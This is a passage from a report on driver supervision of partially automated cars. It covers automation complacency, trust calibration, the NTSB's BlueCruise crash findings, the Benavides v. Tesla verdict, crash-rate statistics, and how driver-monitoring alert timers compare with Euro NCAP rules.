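Bainbridge based her doubts about monitoring on research by Norman Mackworth (1950). In his best-known test, people watched a pointer step around a blank dial and reported the occasional double step. She concluded from his work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention for more than about half an hour to a source of information on which very little happens. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement, and later researchers have observed it in people monitoring partly automated trains, industrial processes and computer networks.

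The vigilance decrement cannot explain every lapse at the wheel. Neither the Philadelphia driver nor the San Antonio driver had spent half an hour watching an uneventful road. The Philadelphia driver had been in hands-free mode for less than a minute and a half. The San Antonio driver had set out about half an hour before his crash, but NTSB found that he had switched between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise several times on the way.

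Automation complacency fits those crashes better. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that it affects performance. After about 20 minutes in their experiment, people were much worse at detecting the automation's failures when its reliability had stayed constant than when it had varied.

The effect appeared only when people had other tasks to do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. Complacency in this sense depends on how people divide their attention between competing tasks. A supervisor with nothing else to do may therefore be fairly safe, at least for the length of an experiment. But partial automation frees drivers to do other things, such as using a phone or a navigation screen, which compete with monitoring for their attention.

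Unreliable warnings can also keep drivers alert. In a simulator study by Bliss and Acton (2003), described by Russell and colleagues, drivers received collision alarms that were right 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Drivers with the 50% alarms collided less often with approaching vehicles than those whose alarms were always right, and checked their mirrors more deliberately before swerving. They also responded to fewer alarms. Making a safety system worse on purpose would be perverse, and Bainbridge had already warned that operators do not trust a computer whose failures have been artificially increased.

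The degree of automation matters as well as its reliability. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system with a low degree might gather and analyse information, while one with a high degree might choose an action and carry it out. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but they performed worse when it failed, and they understood the situation less well. The harm was most likely where automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

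In a car, that boundary separates a collision warning from a system that steers and brakes by itself. In a simulator study by Carsten and colleagues (2012), also included in the review by Russell and colleagues, drivers similarly became more willing to do other tasks as the car took over more of the driving. They paid less attention to the road when the car steered for them than when it only controlled their speed.

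Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. This is a serious objection to applying the results to a power station, but a weaker one for motorway driving, where the supervisor's task is much closer to the laboratory tasks.

### Whether looking away can be rational

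The psychologist Neville Moray and others objected to calling operators complacent just because they missed a failure. Nobody can watch everything all the time, so it makes sense to look less often at things that rarely go wrong, and anyone who does this will occasionally miss a failure. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to show that the operator looked less often than they should have.

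Results from Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) are another reason to be wary of treating complacency as a character flaw. The researchers gave people a questionnaire meant to measure their tendency towards complacency. Lee and See report that when the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of failures and low scorers only 18.7%. They suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

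How often a driver should look depends on the costs. In a simple model, failures happen at rate λ, and a driver can still recover if they look within a time G of the failure. Each look costs the driver c in effort and lost leisure, and each missed failure costs L. A driver who looks once every T seconds, where T is at least G, catches a proportion G/T of failures, so the average loss per unit of time is

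loss = λ·L·(1 − G/T) + c/T

If λ·L·G is greater than c, the loss keeps falling as the driver looks more often, so the best policy is to look at least once every G seconds. If λ·L·G is less than c, the best policy is never to look.

In an assumed example, a car travels at 60 mph, its automation fails once in 50,000 miles, and the driver has three seconds to recover. The automation then fails once in 833 hours, and the chance of a failure in any three-second period (λ·G) is one in a million. Watching the road is worthwhile if a missed failure is at least a million times as bad as the bother of one look. If a look costs one cent, constant watching, at one look every three seconds, costs $12 an hour and is worthwhile if a missed failure would cost more than $10,000. A crash into a stationary car at motorway speed costs far more than that.

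Moray's objection is therefore logically right, but it does not excuse a driver who stops watching the road. Even if the system failed only once in five million miles, the threshold would be $1 million, and US regulators put the cost of a single death above that. But a driver who thinks the car never fails sees no benefit in looking, and their own clean record gives them little reason to change their mind.

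A driver's inattention also endangers other people. In the two BlueCruise crashes, both Ford drivers had minor injuries and three other people died. A driver who considers only their own risk will watch the road less than they should, even if they judge the car accurately.

### How habits change over weeks

Drivers own their cars for years, far longer than the hours a laboratory session lasts. In a four-week trial by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ten drivers used a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. By the end, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Once they were used to the system, they were about 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel when using it as when driving manually.

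Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and drivers who take their hands off the wheel may still be watching the road. But the change is in the direction one would expect when failures are rare, because each week without a failure made supervision seem less necessary.

Other field studies have found less change. In a 2018 study by Russell and colleagues, people drove cars with Level 2 features for four weeks. The drivers generally used the features as intended, and the researchers did not find that the features increased side tasks or time with eyes off the road. Drivers used their phones whether or not the automation was on.

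A study that compares automated with manual driving can find no average difference in attention even if some drivers pay less attention as the weeks go by. Road type also matters, because people tend to switch automation on when driving is easy, which is also when they are most likely to pick up a phone. In their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the earlier literature as mixed. Some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road with automation on, and others did not.

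Drivers' own accounts are poor evidence of whether they were watching the road. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", although he conceded he might have glanced at the navigation screen. In the last half minute before the crash, his car had issued two alerts to look back at the road.

### What drivers are told

Drivers form expectations of a car before they sit in it. Russell and colleagues point out that several news articles had called Tesla's Autopilot "self-driving", and that a YouTube search for it returned about 204,000 results, very few of them made by Tesla. In one video, made for entertainment, the driver plays cards while the car drives.

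A manual can correct such impressions only if the driver reads it and it covers the right points. A careful reader of the Mach-E's manual could have finished it with more confidence in the car than Ford had. The manual tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times and warns that the car may not detect vehicles without tail lights at night. But according to the same manual, the collision warning and emergency braking can detect vehicles ahead, moving or stationary, up to the car's top speed. Ford told NTSB that, in conditions like those of the two crashes, it would not expect the current generation of such systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake.

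Longer manuals did not solve this problem in aviation. The operations manual for a Boeing 727 had 342 pages in 1970, and the one for an Airbus A320 now has roughly 2,700. Airlines eventually began teaching pilots how automation affects their attention, as well as how to operate the automation. Accident rates fell over the same period, though other improvements may have contributed.

Better displays have limits too. In *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025), 16 people drove a modified Volvo XC90 on a public highway near Gothenburg for about 45 minutes. The car had a real Level 2 system and what appeared to be a Level 3 system but was actually a person driving from the back seat with hidden controls. Each participant used two sets of displays, one redesigned to make clear what the car could do and who was responsible.

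The participants made errors with both sets of displays, even though they had received written information and a detailed briefing. They left out necessary actions, took wrong ones, and lost track of which system was on. The researchers concluded from the interviews that drivers' preconceptions were a major cause, but they did not vary the preconceptions to see whether the errors changed. A study of sixteen people can show that such errors occur, but not how common they are.

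Russell and colleagues tested 96 drivers aged 24 to 54 in a 2015 Infiniti Q50 that they had modified so that its steering assistance could be more or less capable. They told each driver that the steering was either highly capable or limited, regardless of the actual setting, so half of the drivers received an accurate briefing and half a misleading one. A safety driver sat in the back with a second steering wheel.

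On public roads, drivers who had been led to expect more of the automated steering were more likely to have their hands off the wheel most of the time, with an odds ratio of 3.1. The steering's actual ability made no significant difference. If 20% of the other drivers had their hands off (an assumed figure), this odds ratio would imply 44% of those with high expectations, making them about twice as likely to do so, not three times. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 9.3, so the true effect could be very small.

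The briefing had less influence on where drivers looked. On the public road, it made no significant difference. On the test track, where the researchers asked people to send texts and watch videos, drivers looked away most when they had been told the steering was good and it was. They looked away for 6.4 percentage points more of the time, or about one extra second in every 15, than drivers of the same car who expected less.

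Halfway through the track session, the car either drifted out of its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that had been hidden by the car ahead. Neither the briefing nor the steering setting significantly affected how long the event took to resolve. In 13 cases, the experimenter stepped in because the driver had done nothing after six seconds. When the slow vehicle appeared, several drivers from all the groups watched it without braking, and said later that they had wanted to "see what the car would do". Waiting did no harm here because the cruise control was able to slow the car in time, but it can be deadly when the car has not detected the obstacle.

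The effect of a briefing may also fade. In a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013), drivers read a correct, an idealised or a wrongly pessimistic description of adaptive cruise control. Their ideas about the system differed at first but converged on its actual behaviour as they used it. Experience can therefore correct misunderstandings about behaviour that drivers see every day, but not about a limitation that appears once in 50,000 miles, which drivers may know only from the description.

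### After a failure

Surviving a failure should correct a driver's excessive trust, and at first it does seem to change behaviour. After the surprise event in the Virginia experiment, the share of time drivers spent looking away from the road fell by 3.2 percentage points, and by 8 points when they had a video to watch. Their odds of having their hands off the wheel most of the time halved.

Yet the drivers' trust ratings for the steering assistance did not change significantly after the event, and they rose by 0.9 on a seven-point scale over the whole session. A researcher relying on the questionnaire alone would have concluded that the event had no effect. Perhaps the drivers felt that the car, or the person in the back seat, had dealt with the event.

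The session lasted four hours, too short to show how long the extra caution persists. A simplified model suggests it may fade quickly. If a failure halves a driver's trust and each later trip without trouble closes 5% of the remaining gap to full trust (assumed figures), trust returns to about 76% after 14 trips and 95% after 45. Someone who drives to and from work five days a week would make 45 trips in under five weeks. If the system fails once in 50,000 miles, the next failure is likely to come years later.

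How trust recovers depends on what it is based on. Lee and See distinguish three bases of trust in automation, which are what it does (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers made it for (purpose). Trust based on only one of these can be fragile. If a driver knows only that the car has always worked, they cannot tell whether a failure was a one-off or a limit that will recur. Knowing that the radar discounts stationary objects lets the driver distrust the car in that situation and keep trusting it in traffic.

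A simulator study of collision warnings by Lees and Lee (2007) suggests that people keep trusting a system when they can understand its mistakes. Drivers lost trust in a system that sounded alarms for no visible reason. But when unnecessary alarms followed real events on the road, drivers trusted the system as much as one that gave only true alarms.

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) calls research on the psychology of trust calibration rather scarce. Most available studies cover hours or weeks, and none of the evidence here follows drivers from one real failure to the next.

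### The Benavides verdict

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to decide how far a manufacturer is responsible for a driver's excessive trust. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

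In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility for the crash and the driver, McGee, the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed McGee alone. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla argued that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

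The jury's division of responsibility is reasonable. McGee knew he had to watch the road, and he looked away to retrieve a phone, as drivers of ordinary cars also do. But the car's name and publicity encouraged him to think it would cope. The verdict is still weak evidence about how the name "Autopilot" affects drivers in general. Jurors heard about one driver and considered the car's design and warnings together, so nobody can tell how much the name contributed.

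### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Excessive trust would matter less if partial automation prevented more crashes than it caused. Tesla has long claimed that it does. Its quarterly safety reports list several million miles travelled per crash for cars using Autopilot, compared with well under one million for the average American car.

These figures compare very different kinds of driving, because drivers use Autopilot mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. The example below assumes that automation has no effect on safety and that everyone crashes once in two million miles on motorways and once in 500,000 miles elsewhere.

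| | Share of miles on motorways | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 95% | 1.74 million |
| Driving manually | 30% | 645,000 |

The cars appear 2.7 times as safe with automation on, only because of where people use it. Other differences also make automation look safer than it is. Teslas are newer than the average car and have automatic emergency braking, which prevents crashes whether or not Autopilot is on. Drivers may also take over when the road becomes difficult, so the hardest miles count as manual. To avoid one distortion, Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the feature was on within five seconds of impact. However, it counts only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, whereas the national figures have included milder ones.

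A manufacturer can also miss crashes. NTSB found that Ford's system for sending data from its cars did not report whether an airbag had gone off, and that manufacturers differed in how many crashes they reported to NHTSA and how they learned of them. NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data are probably incomplete. A company that collects better data can look more dangerous than one that collects less. Even with a complete list of crashes, calculating a crash rate would require knowing how many miles people drove with the automation on.

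Independent researchers avoid some of these problems by comparing similar cars with and without the feature. The IIHS did this with Nissan and BMW models and found no further reduction in crashes from Level 2 automation. But people who pay for the feature may drive differently from those who don't, and the comparison includes miles driven with the feature off.

The second weakness can hide a real benefit. Suppose drivers use the automation for 20% of their miles, mostly on motorways, and only 10% of their crashes would otherwise happen on those miles (assumed figures). Their total crashes would fall by just 5% if the automation prevented half of those crashes, and rise by just 5% if it increased them by half. Either change would be hard to detect. The IIHS result therefore counts against Tesla's claim of a very large benefit, but it is consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

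## Checking whether the driver is paying attention

Drivers tend to stop watching a car that seldom fails, so some cars have a driver monitoring system, which estimates whether the driver is attentive and issues alerts if the driver seems inattentive. Its sensors measure something physical, such as the force on the steering wheel or the direction of the eyes. Because no sensor can measure attention directly, the software infers from these measurements whether the driver is ready to act.

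### What the sensors measure

A torque sensor measures the turning force the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. The software treats this force as a sign that the driver is holding the wheel, and therefore probably watching the road. But a driver with a light grip on a straight road may apply too little force to register, and another may rest a heavy hand on the wheel while reading a phone. Torque monitoring can also be slow. In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, the first alert comes after 15 seconds without torque, according to the NTSB. At 74.7 mph, a car travels about 500 m in that time.

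A touch sensor in the rim of the wheel can detect a hand that applies no force, but it cannot detect where the driver is looking. Holding the wheel also did not prevent crashes on the Volvo test track.

A camera facing the driver provides more direct evidence. Its software can measure which way the head points or estimate the direction of gaze. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) tests both, because people look away in different ways. In an "owl" movement, the head turns and the eyes follow, while in a "lizard" movement the eyes move but the face stays pointed at the road. Software that tracks only the head misses a driver who glances down at a screen without moving their head.

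Anything that hides the eyes can cause the same problem. To earn points from Euro NCAP, a system must work in bright daylight and near darkness, for all skin tones, and for drivers wearing clear glasses or a face mask. It may stop working when the driver wears dark sunglasses or a hat, but the car must then tell the driver within ten seconds.

The camera can also measure how long the eyelids stay closed. Euro NCAP counts one to two seconds as a microsleep, three seconds or more as sleep, and six seconds or more as a sign that the driver is unresponsive. Detecting a tired or drunk driver whose eyes are open requires a different test. The monitor in the Mach-Es that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia could not detect drowsiness or impairment. Ford had a separate feature that looked for signs of drowsiness in the driver's steering, but it worked only when the driver was steering by hand,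 so it did not work while BlueCruise was on.

Even a perfect measurement of gaze would not show what the driver had noticed. Some of the Volvo drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. The Philadelphia driver's monitor recorded her as watching the road, although she was probably looking at a phone in front of her.

### How the alert timer works

A gaze monitor starts a timer when the driver's eyes leave the road. If the timer reaches a threshold before the driver looks back, the car issues an alert. If the driver still does not look back, the alerts become more insistent, and the car may eventually slow down.

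The 2022 Mach-E warned drivers who looked off the road for five seconds. The visual alert and chime came at once, unless the driver was looking at the instrument cluster behind the wheel, in which case the visual alert appeared there first and the chime followed three seconds later. If the driver remained inattentive, the car added a constant sound and a vibration or other physical cue. It then braked to 6.2 mph, or to a complete stop if it could not detect the lane lines.

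A 0.2-second look at the road normally reset the timer to zero. A driver could therefore alternate between looking away for 4.8 seconds and glancing up for 0.2 seconds indefinitely without an alert. That driver would be looking away 96% of the time and, at 74.7 mph, would travel about 160 m between glances.

The alternative is to add up glances over a longer period. Euro NCAP defines repeated short distractions as looking away from the road for a total of ten seconds within 30 seconds, though carmakers may propose other methods. The total must not return to zero every time the driver glances up. NTSB reports that under the October 2025 version of the rules, only a two-second look at the road could reset it. In the July 2026 version of Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the manufacturer declares how long that look must be.

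The table applies both methods to three assumed patterns of looking. It leaves out Euro NCAP's separate limit on single long glances.

| Pattern, repeated | Time looking away | Five-second timer that any glance resets | Ten seconds in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 s away, 0.2 s on the road | 96% | No alert | Alert after 10.4 s |
| 2.9 s away, 2 s on the road | 59% | No alert | Alert after 16 s, or none if two seconds reset the total |
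| 1 s away, 4 s on the road | 20% | No alert | No alert |

Adding up glances away from the road catches the most dangerous pattern, but how much more it catches depends on how easily the total resets. If it resets too easily, a driver can spend more than half the time looking elsewhere without triggering an alert. If resetting it is too hard, the car may alert someone who is driving well, because checking the mirrors also takes the eyes off the road ahead. Euro NCAP lets carmakers treat glances that serve driving differently from glances at a phone or a navigation screen.

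### The San Antonio crash

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston after visiting a friend in San Antonio. He had bought his Mach-E new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. He was in the centre lane of Interstate 10 with BlueCruise in hands-free mode, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The road was dry, straight and lit, with little traffic.

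A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. Its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, and its hazard lights were flashing when police arrived.

A woman in a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford noticed the Honda and changed lanes. She estimated that she saw the crash in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later. NTSB concluded from her account and the long straight road that the Ford had not been directly behind her and that the crash was not a cut-out. The Honda was in view for about 1,300 ft, or 12 seconds, and NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had enough time to recognise it and begin to avoid it.

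The Ford driver was looking away for much of that time. His car alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away continuously for five or eight seconds. The data do not show which, but if he was looking at the central screen, the combined alert would have come after five. The second time, he started looking away at least 13 seconds before impact, so the Honda came into view while he was looking elsewhere.

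The monitoring module recorded where the driver looked during the last five seconds. The distances in the table follow from the car's speed, and the timer values follow from the reset rule.

| Seconds before impact | Looking at | Distance to the Honda at the start | Ford's timer at the end | Total time away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 167 m | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 m | 0 | 1.4 s |
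| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 107 m | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 m | 0 | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 40 m | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 m | 0 | 4.0 s |

He looked at the road for only one second out of five, but the software rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no further alert. The timer may have been running when the recording began, but after that it never passed 1.6 seconds. Each glance at the screen was also shorter than the two-second maximum NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car devices. The danger came from how little time he spent looking at the road between glances.

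He had his last good chance to brake when he looked at the road 3.6 seconds before impact. The Honda was 120 m away, close enough for an attentive driver to perceive that the gap was closing. If he had kept looking, responded within 1.5 seconds and braked at 7 m/s² (assumed figures), he would have hit the Honda at about 26 mph instead of nearly 75. He might also have steered around it.

Afterwards, he told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." When Ford's representatives spoke to him two weeks later, he did not remember any alerts. The NTSB concluded that the navigation system had probably distracted him, but it could not obtain the records of his second phone. It found no evidence of fatigue. The monitor's only photograph, from two seconds before impact, appears to show one eye closed and the other partly open, but a single photograph cannot distinguish sleepiness from a blink.

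### What a stricter monitor would have done

NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, adding two looks of five or eight seconds each to the four seconds in the table. However, the first of those looks began 34 to 37 seconds before impact, so only its last second falls within the final 30. The known total is therefore 10 to 13 seconds, and the true total could be higher because the data do not cover every glance. Even the lower figure reaches Euro NCAP's ten-second limit.

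The next table estimates when stricter rules would have issued an alert, compared with the actual alert at eight seconds.

| Rule | If he had looked away for 5 s before each alert | If he had looked away for 8 s before each alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert after a single look of 3 s | 10 s before impact | 13 s before impact |
| Alert after a single look of 4.5 s | 8.5 s before impact | 11.5 s before impact |
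| Alert after a total of 10 s in 30 | 8 s before impact | 14 s before impact |

The last row assumes that nothing reset the total between the two alerts. The driver had at least 13 seconds in which he could have reset it by looking at the road for two seconds. If he did, the total might not have reached ten seconds again before the crash. If his final pattern of glances had continued, adding them up would have produced an alert after 12.4 seconds, but Ford's timer would never have produced one.

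The alert came early enough for the driver to stop, though an earlier one might still have helped. The Ford was then about 267 m from the Honda, and stopping would have taken 163 m even with a response time of 2.5 seconds. The problem was that the driver could cancel the alert by glancing at the road and then return to the screen.

The glance may also have told him very little. Unless he noticed the Honda's hazard lights, he had little sign that it was stationary until looming became visible, about 4.2 seconds before impact. A monitor that made him watch the road for two seconds after the alert could therefore have let him look back at the screen before the danger was apparent. To prevent this crash, the monitor would have had to keep his attention on the road for about four seconds, or the car would have had to slow down.

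### Whether alerts and lockouts change behaviour

Alerts can get a driver to do what the monitor requires. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the car twice alerted the driver to hold the wheel, and each time it detected his hands within two seconds. It is harder to tell whether drivers keep paying attention after the alert stops.

In a field study cited by NTSB, Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that drivers using a Level 2 system that monitored steering torque received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. Drivers therefore often failed the check, although some may have had their hands on the wheel without applying enough force. The warning rate does not show how much worse they would have behaved without warnings.

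Drivers can also learn how little the monitor requires. The Tesla driver in a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, which the NTSB reported on in 2017, had Autopilot on for 37 minutes of the trip. The car detected torque from his hands for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of that time. In a later crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone while Autopilot steered. Some drivers trick the sensors, so safety ratings now test how easy that is.

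A driver who finds supervision tedious has an incentive to do the least that keeps the automation running. If a brief touch of the wheel or a 0.2-second glance is enough, the driver learns to do only that. With a good monitor, the easiest way to avoid alerts resembles real supervision. A good gaze monitor therefore requires long looks at the road, repeated often enough for the driver to notice when something changes.

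Better automation can also undo some of the benefit of monitoring. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with later systems, which could steer continuously for longer, than with earlier systems from the same manufacturer. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of three makes of car and found that the proportion who felt comfortable treating their system as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across the makes. Owners who felt more comfortable also reported doing more things unrelated to driving. A survey cannot show whether the comfort or the behavior came first, but the range suggests that a monitoring design that works for one group of owners may be too weak for another.

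A lockout gives drivers a stronger reason to pay attention because they lose the automation if they repeatedly ignore the road. Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) rewards cars that withdraw assisted driving for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. Such a lockout would probably not have helped in San Antonio, because the car's data cover about 25 minutes of the trip and contain only two combined gaze alerts, both in the last half minute. A monitor with a lower threshold might have counted a third distraction in time.

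Lockouts return the driving to someone who has just shown poor attention, and the prospect of losing the feature may encourage drivers to deceive the monitor. They are still worth having, because a driver who knows that the car will no longer steer has a much clearer reason to look up. To find out how well lockouts work, researchers would need to compare similar drivers with and without them over months, including how drivers behave after their first lockout.

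### Rules and ratings

Europe has gone further than the United States in regulating driver monitoring. The European Union has required distraction-warning systems in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. These systems must monitor the driver's gaze and warn distracted drivers, whether or not partial automation is on. UN Regulation 171, which applies in many countries outside the United States, requires Level 2 systems to monitor the driver's engagement.

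Euro NCAP can lower a car's safety rating, but it cannot ban the car. Auto Express reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts are worth 25 points from 2026, up from two. A car with an assisted-driving system can earn these points only if it gets at least half marks for driver monitoring in that mode and at least half for how well it cooperates with the driver's steering. Systems that rely on steering torque alone to detect hands on the wheel earn no points for that detection.

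The table compares the Ford monitor with Euro NCAP's rules.

| | Single long look away | Repeated short looks | What resets the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Mach-E, 2022 | 5 s | Not counted | Normally a 0.2 s look at the road |
| Euro NCAP, manual driving | 3 to 4 s | 10 s in 30, or another accepted method | A look whose length the manufacturer declares |
| Euro NCAP, assisted driving | Up to 1.5 times the manual limit | As in manual driving | As in manual driving |

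A car that alerts the driver after three seconds of looking away in manual driving may wait 4.5 seconds in assisted driving. This seems perverse, since drivers are most tempted to stop watching when the automation is on. By the same ratio, a car that waits four seconds could wait six, longer than the Ford limit that the NTSB criticised. The best argument for the longer limit is that drivers may ignore or switch off a monitor that alerts them too often. Euro NCAP also requires the timing to depend on conditions such as whether pedestrians are present or a vehicle is close ahead, but the car can adjust only for hazards its sensors detect.

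A lockout earns up to four points, but the total for detecting distraction is capped at 20, and a car can reach that cap without a lockout. A manufacturer whose system already scores 20 therefore gains no points by adding one.

Euro NCAP also rewards cars that use the monitor to adjust their safety systems. When the driver looks away, the car can make its collision warning or automatic braking more sensitive, and it must do so within a second to pass the test. This makes sense because a needless warning does less harm when the driver is distracted. In manual driving, a car that offers both distraction warnings and this kind of intervention may stop the warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged one. That spares drivers some annoyance, but it removes the only protection against an obstacle that the car fails to detect.

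If the driver does not look back at the road within three seconds of a warning, Euro NCAP allows the car to treat them as unresponsive and bring itself to a controlled stop. Euro NCAP's distraction version of this test requires the test driver to keep looking down for at least 14 seconds. The Honda in San Antonio was in view for only 12 seconds. An automatic stop can help a driver who has fainted, but it may come too late when an obstacle appears.

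These tests measure whether a car detects prescribed behaviour, such as a test driver looking at a chosen spot, and how soon it gives an alert. The laboratory checks only part of what the manufacturer claims. The most advanced phone test leaves out a phone held directly in front of the driver, close to where the Philadelphia driver held hers. A car can therefore pass even if no one has shown that its alerts keep ordinary drivers attentive.

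In the United States, IIHS began rating the safeguards in partial automation in 2024. IIHS tests how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it notices an object in the driver's hand, and how well it resists attempts to deceive it. NTSB notes that both IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems, although their assessments of some cars differed. A system can compare favourably and still be inadequate if most of the others are poor.

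The US has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020, NTSB recommended that NHTSA and SAE International develop one together. NHTSA said in 2025 that SAE International had shown a lack of interest, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to do the work itself. It presented initial research that November. In March 2026, NTSB asked NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have monitors that can add up short glances, tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at something held in front of it, and repeat alerts soon enough to keep looks away short. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles. NTSB cannot enforce either recommendation, and neither covers cars already on the road.

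Some manufacturers have tightened monitoring without a US standard. In 2017, NTSB began urging six carmakers to stop relying on steering torque as the only sign of attention. It classifies five of their responses as acceptable so far and one as unacceptable. Ford was not among the six because it did not yet make Level 2 cars. It combined torque sensing with a camera from the start of BlueCruise, which NTSB considers an improvement on torque alone. But Ford also used the camera to let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which gave them less to do.

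## Designs that keep the operator involved or do without a last-second rescue

A driver monitoring system is meant to keep people watching the road while they have almost nothing to do. Designers can also give the person more of the driving, so that watching the road becomes part of the work, or limit the vehicle so that a late human response does less harm.

Cabrall (2019), in *Human Factors of Monitoring Driving Automation*, sorts the proposed remedies for fading attention into six themes. Three of them avoid having the driver supervise, completely or in part. The NTSB also prefers changing the design over warning the driver. None of the drivers in its Level 2 crash investigations was new to the system, so telling them more about it would probably not have helped much.

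### Sharing the steering

When a car steers itself, a motor turns the steering. In shared steering, the driver and the motor both act on the wheel, and the car follows their combined effort. A simplified model treats the motor as a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the software has chosen:

θ = θ_auto + (T_driver + T_road)/K

Here θ is the wheel's angle, θ_auto the software's chosen angle, T_driver the driver's turning force, T_road the force from bumps and wind, and K the stiffness of the spring. A driver who applies 2 newton-metres (N·m) moves the wheel by only 1° if the spring is stiff (2 N·m per degree), but by 4° if it is soft (0.5 N·m per degree). The soft spring also lets a gust that applies 0.5 N·m move the wheel by 1° instead of 0.25°, so the car wanders more in its lane (all figures assumed).

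NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) in which shared steering made lane-keeping less precise but kept drivers more engaged. Drivers can feel that the car does not hold its lane perfectly, and this discourages them from relying on it too much. The benefit disappears in hands-free driving. BlueCruise let drivers make small steering corrections without switching it off, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver appeared to be resting her forearms on it.

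A gentler version of steering support helps only when the car drifts too far from the centre of the lane. Petermeijer and colleagues (2015) found that it avoided the complacency that continuous support produced. But the driver has to do all the ordinary steering, so the feature offers less of the comfort most buyers want from it.

Carmakers can also ask the driver to approve individual manoeuvres. In BMW's newest motorway system, the driver confirms an automatic lane change by looking in the correct direction, according to DonanımHaber's *Mercedes’in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor*. That gives the driver a reason to check the next lane. Asking for approval doesn't help when the car stays in its lane and drives towards a stationary vehicle, because there is no manoeuvre to approve.

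A driver who steers all the time may still expect the car to brake. On the Volvo test track, drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as those who did not have to.

### Letting the person drive, with the car as backup

In another design, the person drives and the car takes control only when the person stops paying attention. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tested this at Delft University of Technology in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*. They had 91 students drive in a simple desktop simulator and analyzed the data from 89 of them. Everyone also did a memory task on a laptop to one side, which made it hard to keep looking at the road.

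Some participants kept a hand on the wheel or both hands off it while supervising a car that steered and controlled its own speed. Others drove while an eye tracker followed their gaze, and the car took control when the system classified them as distracted. A third group drove without automation. Each drive lasted less than three minutes and included a fallen tree and then a stalled motorcycle. The automated cars were set to 70 km/h (43 mph), and the researchers programmed the automation to drive into both obstacles to simulate a silent failure. A supervisor had about five seconds to respond to the tree and two to the motorcycle.

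Supervisors did not respond in 16 of 52 encounters (31%). Drivers with backup did not notice the obstacle, or did not try to avoid it, in 3 of 102 (3%). Supervisors were visually distracted for 75% of the drive, compared with 54% for drivers with backup and 53% for those without automation.

The comparison between 31% and 3% favours backup more than it should, because the researchers measured the two figures differently. For supervisors, they looked for steering or braking in the recorded data. For drivers with backup, who were already steering, they relied on the experimenter's notes about whether the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle.

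The collision counts are much worse for backup:

| How participants drove | Drivers | Hit the tree | Hit the motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without automation | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Car took over whenever they were distracted | 26 | 10 | 2 |
| Car took over only if they were distracted and it predicted a collision or a road departure | 25 | 20 | 13 |

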